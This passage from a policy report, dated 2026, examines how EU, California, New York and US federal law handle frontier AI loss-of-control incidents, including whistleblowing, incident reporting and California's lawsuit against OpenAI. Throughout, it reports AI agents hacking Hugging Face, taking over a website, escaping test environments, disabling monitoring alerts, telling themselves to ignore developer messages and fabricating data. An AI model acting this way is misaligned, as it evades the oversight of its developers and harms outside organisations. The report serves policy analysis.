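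OpenAI's structure doesn't clearly match the Code. Its safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose title covers both research and safety, so she doesn't look like the separate executive the Code describes. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, might qualify if she counts as part of top management, but she reports to Glaese. OpenAI could reply that the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee provides the missing independence. The AI Office might accept that, and it has the right to ask for evidence, because signatories must be able to show it the key decisions in their risk management. It could use that right to find out who approved OpenAI's return to training on 1 October.

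### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as a deliberate escalation. The Office can first demand documents, and can fine a company that ignores the demand or gives misleading answers. It can then test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can use these powers from 2 August 2026. That date is thirteen days after OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

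The unit that does this work has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100. They had also asked for a group to track where AI development is heading, because the Office's staff were so busy with deadlines that nobody had that job.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but named no recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She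 said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

Virkkunen was more specific in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI over Hugging Face and to Anthropic over a model that got into three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She didn't mention who inside each company was responsible for the risk, though the Code gives her officials grounds to ask.

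The Commission is also looking into an incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website. A spokesman told The Brussels Times that OpenAI had sent an incident report (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

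*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open formal cases against the two companies in December, although the decision might slip into January. The Commission was assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

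The Commission may have to show that the Act applies before it can fine anyone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so the company has a reasonable argument that the exemption applies.

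The Commission could reasonably answer that OpenAI's duties for Sol extend to the version with reduced safeguards that it was testing. Stan reports that Sol was one of the models involved, and OpenAI was bringing it to market at about that time. The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development after release, and it counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. OpenAI's duties for Sol still wouldn't obviously extend to the research model. If the Commission loses this argument, the AI Act will do little to regulate the period when loss of control is hardest for outsiders to see.

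### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer above both thresholds must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, two of which are directly relevant to this report's question.

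The first is internal governance. A developer must explain how it makes sure that staff carry out the framework. It doesn't have to appoint a risk owner, separate the people who assess a model from those who want to launch it, or give anyone a veto, so a company could comply by describing a committee that meets twice a year.

The framework must also cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't define. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

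These are a real improvement on having no rules, since they cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. But the developer decides what counts as dangerous, how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed a model to lie under pressure up to half the time, and SB 53 sets no limit that this figure would exceed. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own rules or making false statements about them, but not for writing weak rules and following them.

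Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California has been able to enforce a company's promise to stop training, which was previously a matter of reputation. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer modest promises. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to stop dangerous training in February 2026, but it gave other reasons, which may be the whole explanation.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act drops the ban, cuts the penalties by 90% and adopts California's approach of a published framework. It also adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. The office's staff should at least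 learn to recognise a weak framework, though they can't forbid one.

### Why lawmakers let companies write the rules

Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The state requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records, which officials then check. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from more familiar rules that prescribe equipment or methods, such as a guard on every saw, or set a result, such as a limit on the smoke from a chimney.

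Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works best where firms differ a lot from one another and the state can't easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Nobody can directly measure how close a model is to escaping control, and a rule about test environments written in 2024 would have been useless for the agents of 2026. Developers know the most about their own models, so it makes some sense to start with what they know.

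There is fairly good evidence that the approach can work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied American factories that handled toxic chemicals. Fourteen states had laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce pollution, though most didn't require them to carry out the plans. Factories under these laws still cut their releases by nearly 30% more than others did. Managers seem to have found savings once they had to look for them. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the cheap improvements had run out.

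That pattern is a concern if the idea is applied to AI. Wasted chemicals cost a factory money, so much of what the plan recommended was in the factory's own interest. Some measures against loss of control also serve the company's interest, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, but the expensive ones don't. Postponing a training run by two months helps everybody else at least as much as the company that does it, and a company that only has to write a plan will tend to leave such measures out.

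The known weakness of relying on a firm's plan is that the firm can write an excellent one and change nothing. Officials who check the plan mostly see documents rather than the work itself. They can partly fix this by inspecting the work, as American nuclear inspectors do, but that takes specialists whom governments struggle to hire. The cheaper alternative is to rely on people who already work for the firm, as aviation regulators have tried on a large scale.

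### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 a unit within Boeing managed the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA, so the company both paid and supervised them. By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

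Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020.

The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's formal safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and none of them reported it to the agency.

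The committee also published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees doing the FAA's work who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. So two years before the first crash, Boeing had written evidence that some of these employees felt pressured by the company.

The FAA did little to restrain Boeing. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance over how well the design protected the rudder cables from engine debris. Hiring independent inspectors would not have helped if their managers overruled them.

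Delegation can work. American airlines had an outstanding safety record during decades of delegation, and the FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to take all the work back. The main change at Boeing was that representatives in the new unit answered to the company's managers, whereas earlier ones had dealt directly with the FAA.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who represent it and by penalising supervisors who pressure them. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. Safety staff at an AI company also depend on its managers for their pay and job security.

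AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was. Boeing needed a certificate before it could sell the 737 MAX, and the FAA could ground the aircraft afterwards, which it did three days after the second crash. No AI developer needs a certificate to train, use or release a model. A developer's safety staff don't act for regulators, and the developer alone decides which of their findings go into the report that regulators read. The EU AI Office, which has 36 people, can demand the findings left out, but officials in California can't.

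### What Congress is considering

Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government some of the powers that California and New York lack, but none is law yet.

| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could order | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Yearly auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use if catastrophe is imminent | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day for defying an order |
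| "Kill switch" bill | Officials who would write the detailed rules | Shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including loss of control | $2 million a day for having no switch; $20 million a day for ignoring an order |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Block the release of a model judged unsafe | No text published |

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed proposal. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. A large developer would have to publish a framework covering decisions about release and internal use, as in California. An independent auditor would check every year that the company followed it. The framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If those requirements were strict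 enough, a company could not comply by writing weak rules for itself and following them.

The strictest tier covers companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards were acceptable. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

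The secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, or a final order for 90 days if it is supported by written findings. Renewing a final order would require new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The bill's greatest advantage over the laws in force is that these orders could apply to training and internal use, so they would cover a research model like the one behind the July attack.

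Two of its definitions look weak. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure several major diseases could use this test to justify a very high risk, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer. The word "imminent" is a problem because a company can lose control gradually. If each new model were slightly better at avoiding its monitors than the last, disaster might never look imminent to officials.

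Trahan proposed revisions in November 2026 that address some of this. Developers would be assigned evaluators, rather than choosing and hiring their own verifiers as in the July text. The government could issue corrective orders, which would presumably let officials require a repair before an emergency. A new office in the Commerce Department would handle the work. Given Boeing's experience, assigned evaluators would be a clear improvement, because a developer couldn't replace one who gave bad news with a more agreeable one. Evaluators would still depend on the company for much of what they saw.

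Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wants the bill to include rules on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such rules would address the July failure more directly than the audit provisions. But they might become outdated quickly, which is the usual objection to prescribing methods. A separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still only an outline.

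The Senate draft comes from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) attributes these details to unnamed Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters. The negotiators disagree about who should run the safety tests. Cruz has described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats, which suggests that the final text could leave out loss of control. A power to block releases would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage in July.

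Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the "kill switch" bill on 23 July, three days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

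A switch would help if a company refused to stop or had built something it couldn't stop. Neither was the case in July. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment but didn't know its agents were carrying it out, and officials in Washington knew even less. In September OpenAI did know and still took two and a half hours to halt the work, and a government order is unlikely to have arrived sooner.

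The government has already cut off customers' access to a model without needing any of these bills. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls are poorly suited to halting unsafe models because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners and include no test for when a model is safe enough to return.

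The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Companies would get a hearing and a time limit, but the government would have somewhat less flexibility in how it responds.

### The dispute over state law

The harder political question is how a federal law would affect state laws. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden certain state AI rules for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft appeared just after Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

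The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would bar states only from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. States could keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for children, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal penalties. Trahan's summary says the clause is "aimed at" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, although California might be able to argue from the word "new" that its existing law survives.

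California would gain more than it lost under the federal bill as written, because SB 53 has no audits, no power to stop a model and much smaller penalties. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and welcomed its narrower override of state law. But Congress could weaken the audits before passing the bill, or a later administration could leave the new office without staff. In either case, the states would have lost the right to pass stronger rules of their own.

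Twenty civil-society organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act before it was cut back.

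In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind. The company had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in dealing with one set of rules instead of several, but that doesn't make the audits less useful. Opposing them would also have been awkward because the company had just caused the year's worst incident.

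The White House has put more effort into opposing state AI laws than into creating federal duties for developers. In an order signed in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. Another order, on AI innovation and security, followed on 1 June 2026. For outside checks on developers, the administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, which a company can abandon without breaking any law.

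*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on an AI safety forum, points out that the FRONTIER Act as introduced also left out the earlier draft's job protection for employees who report a danger, although it let them report one to the new under secretary.

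## How do warnings and incidents reach the outside, and who can be held liable?

OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, and California's safety law did not require OpenAI to report it. Regulators, directors and courts can act only on dangers they know about, and at first only the developer's staff know about most of them. The information gets out mainly when an employee speaks up, the company reports an incident, or a court orders the company to hand over its records in a lawsuit.

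### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox published the terms that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce it.

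In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that ban criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after those routes have failed.

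The letter's main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks from AI were not yet illegal. An engineer who warned in 2024 that a model might escape its test environment probably could not have named a law that was being broken.

### Whom the law protects now

California partly accepted this argument. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law itself, but only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

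SB 53 protects staff who report to regulators or internally, and it requires large developers to maintain anonymous channels, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The company must pass reports from these channels to its officers and directors every quarter, which gives the board one source of bad news that executives haven't chosen. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper instead.

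The remedies are weak too. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. Such lawsuits would burden employees more than the company, which has lawyers on staff.

European law protects more people but covers fewer kinds of warning. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They cover contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. They also let people go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. But whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that a company broke the Act, so the rules don't cover warnings about dangers that involve no breach.

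Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial danger to public safety, whether or not it is illegal, and would entitle those who win their cases to double back pay. The bill appears to be still pending, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such protection.

### Who gains and loses when a safety team is split up

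California's definition of who is protected depends on a person's duties, so a reorganisation can change who qualifies without anyone mentioning it. For example, if a company breaks up a 30-person team that tests for catastrophic risks, its members can no longer cite the team's purpose to show that they qualify.

One tester joins the cybersecurity group and keeps the same job, so she almost certainly stays covered. Another moves to a product team and checks whether the model makes mistakes in company accounts. If he finds the model hiding errors from its monitors, he would have to persuade a court that his new job includes assessing the risk of a critical safety incident, and he may well fail.

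Other people gain protection. A research manager who must now write the safety case for her own training run is clearly assessing risk, and an on-call engineer with orders to pause a run when an alarm goes off arguably is too. OpenAI's new rules of August and September 2026 gave duties like these to research and infrastructure staff, and probably brought some of them within the definition. Spreading safety work across more staff may therefore protect more people while making each person's claim harder to prove. LawAI calls the scope of the term ambiguous, and an employee who wrongly assumes she is covered finds out only after losing her job.

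The staff who noticed the agents' message board in May and June were in this position. Whether they counted as covered employees depends on job descriptions that outsiders haven't seen. If they didn't, calling the attorney general in June would have been risky, because the agents had broken OpenAI's rules but no obvious law. The same call in late July, after the break-in, could have counted as reporting a suspected crime under California's general whistleblower law. People outside the definition are therefore better protected after the harm has happened than when a report could still prevent it.

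A company could remove most of this doubt by listing the covered posts and updating the list after every reorganisation. The list would not help most of Google DeepMind's staff in London, because SB 53 applies only to people whose employment contracts come under Californian law. British law separately protects workers who report a danger to health or safety. The list also would not help embedded assessors, who fall outside the definition because they aren't employees of the developer.

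### What former insiders told New York

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI companies were "gambling" with people's lives. On 5 October he testified before all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026) reported the hearing in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. A subpoena helps a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because a company can hardly punish someone for giving answers that the law compels.

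Coxon thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could cause human extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These are personal judgements, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of AI researchers. Coxon's description of daily work is better evidence. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor could test that claim by comparing the volume of new code with records of who reviewed it.

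Kokotajlo argued that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, and OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

Turner gave the most detailed account of raising an objection internally. He opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon, and sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives. Turner says they never finished evaluating the proposals, and Google signed in the meantime. This is only Turner's account, and the dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than loss of control. But his objection reached the top of the company in writing, which is about as good a channel as an employee can hope for, and still nobody was required to answer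 it before Google signed.

SB 53 would have done little to help Turner even if he was a covered employee, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk is. They may have been answering honestly, since experts disagree widely. The answer is still awkward because the companies' safety frameworks require someone to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it is unclear what estimate that person would compare with the limit.

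### How soon a company must report an incident

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect.

The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

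On 16 September 2026, OpenAI added voluntary targets for how quickly it discloses safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). When an employee flags a case, safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed time limit.

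The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face attack, counting from Monday 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI adopted its targets only afterwards, so the dates based on them are hypothetical.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for this attack | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 4 August | The state said the attack didn't qualify |
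| New York RAISE Act | The company determines that an incident occurred | 23 July | Not in force until January 2027, with a definition close to California's |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | The company learns that its model was involved | 25 July | Whether the rules reach a research model in testing |
| OpenAI, ready for disclosure | Not clear; perhaps when staff assign the track | 28 July | A case involving another company would probably be on the slower track |
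| OpenAI, minor investigation | As above | 5 August | As above |
| OpenAI, larger investigation | As above | None | No limit to enforce |

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That was a day after it made the connection and ahead of every deadline in the table, although its detailed report took until 26 August. Most of the delay came before it made the connection, while different groups of staff each knew part of what had happened.

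The starting date therefore matters more than the number of days. If the 15 days had run from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 12 July, while the attack was still going on. But SB 53 doesn't explain when a company has "discovered" something that one team has seen and another would recognise as serious, so poor internal communication could give a developer more time to report.

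### Where the law is unclear before release

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. Because nobody was hurt, the attack could qualify only under the law's rule on deception, which excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, which isn't quite the same as deception, so the exception may not have applied. The state evidently didn't think the remaining conditions were met.

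A later case seems to fit the law better. In early October, Boone writes, OpenAI reported that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off during ordinary use inside the company. If the agents did this by deception and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell the state. The public can't check whether OpenAI did, because reports to the state are confidential.

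OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not agents that read secrets in OpenAI's own systems, or that escape to the internet and do little there. Those cases could warn regulators with the least harm done. OpenAI does want stronger protection against models that evade internal controls, but such protection would not necessarily include reporting these events.

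*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. On that view, the reporting threshold is in the wrong place, because a state that receives reports only of injuries will learn little from the many escapes that harm nobody.

Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. The six incidents that OpenAI published in September included a model that left itself instructions to ignore developer messages and another that searched for leaked passwords and then made up earnings data. The earliest dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. OpenAI was quicker after the escape of 20 September, announcing the resulting halt to training around 28 September, the sixth business day after the escape.

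A voluntary system is weak because the company decides what to include. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and some cases may still be under investigation. Even so, outsiders could not have known about the longer list until the state demanded information. An OpenAI employee whose proposal to publish a case is rejected can appeal to senior leadership, who would have to explain the incident to investors.

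### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

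The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes four main accusations against OpenAI. It alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public that such tests took place under strict control while breaking its own internal policies, and that it obstructed the investigation by supplying little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

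Bonta relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which fits the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, and has traditionally applied to problems such as blocked roads or polluted rivers. The complaint's heading doesn't cite SB 53, which would make sense if the state thinks the attack fell outside that law's reporting rules.

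The nuisance claim is the less predictable of the two. Californian cities and counties sued lead paint makers under this theory and eventually settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case, partly because the judges didn't want nuisance law to cover every harmful product. OpenAI will presumably make a similar argument, but California is challenging how the company runs its experiments, which is closer to a factory polluting a river than to the sale of a harmful product.

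The state wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, return the money that people lost, surrender profits, and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control and two defendants would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a violation for each of a million Californian customers who had read misleading assurances, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges have a lot of discretion here and usually set penalties well below the theoretical maximum.

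A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor every test or report every escape, which the state's AI law doesn't do. The lawsuit also gives the state a stronger way to get evidence, since a court can compel OpenAI to produce internal messages and make its executives testify under oath, a power that none of the embedded assessors has.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to its technical report, the separate independent report, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI's point about other laboratories is a fair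 complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

The case has just begun. Bonta was still publicising the filing on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a ruling on the main questions is unlikely before 2027.

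Four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same court system that month, also under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they list further incidents, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They ask for court orders, not damages. Their first serious obstacle may be that private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property.

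### Negligence, strict liability and a model that escapes

A person or business harmed by an escaped model would normally sue for compensation in one of two ways.

To prove negligence, the victim has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. Under strict liability, which applies mainly to defective products and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

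Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June 2026, includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability among its ten counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to be held personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. These suits are mostly about ChatGPT, a product that people chose to use and that allegedly hurt them. By contrast, the model mainly responsible for the July attack was not for sale, and the victim was not a customer.

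This makes product liability a poor fit, because it usually requires a company to have put a product on the market. Negligence fits better but has difficulties of its own:

- There is no settled standard of care for testing a model that can hack. OpenAI's own rules from August may help to create one, because a court could compare the company's later conduct with them.
- The victim has to trace the harm to a careless decision among thousands made during training and testing, and the developer holds nearly all the records.
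- Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak hadn't damaged their property or injured anyone. Much of the harm from a hack is of this kind, such as a week of lost sales while engineers check the servers.
- A human hacker is liable for a deliberate wrong. No human at OpenAI intended this attack, and a model is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

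The remaining option is to hold developers strictly liable by treating frontier training as an unusually dangerous activity. Courts generally reserve that category for risks that stay high even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of this year's incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. If the experts are right, strict liability doesn't apply, but the developer looks negligent. Arguing that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably would help a developer defend against a negligence claim but make strict liability harder to avoid. OpenAI's remark about a challenge common to every laboratory leans towards that argument, and may hurt the company in court.

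Lawmakers could settle the question of liability, but California's chose not to. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 passed after its supporters traded away liability provisions.

### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance works well for losses that are fairly common, limited in size and unlikely to hit every customer at once. An insurer could reasonably cover the cost of investigating a hack like July's and compensating the victim. It could also improve safety by refusing cover, or charging more, unless the company monitored every test. The insurer would need a record of past incidents to set a sensible price, so fuller disclosure would also help here.

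Insurance can't cover everything, even in an ordinary case. California bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself.

Catastrophic loss is harder to insure, because one escaped model could damage thousands of insured businesses on the same day and insurers have no history from which to estimate the odds. According to the campaign groups' complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. This warning is hard to dismiss as boilerplate, even though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in investor filings because leaving one out exposes them to lawsuits.

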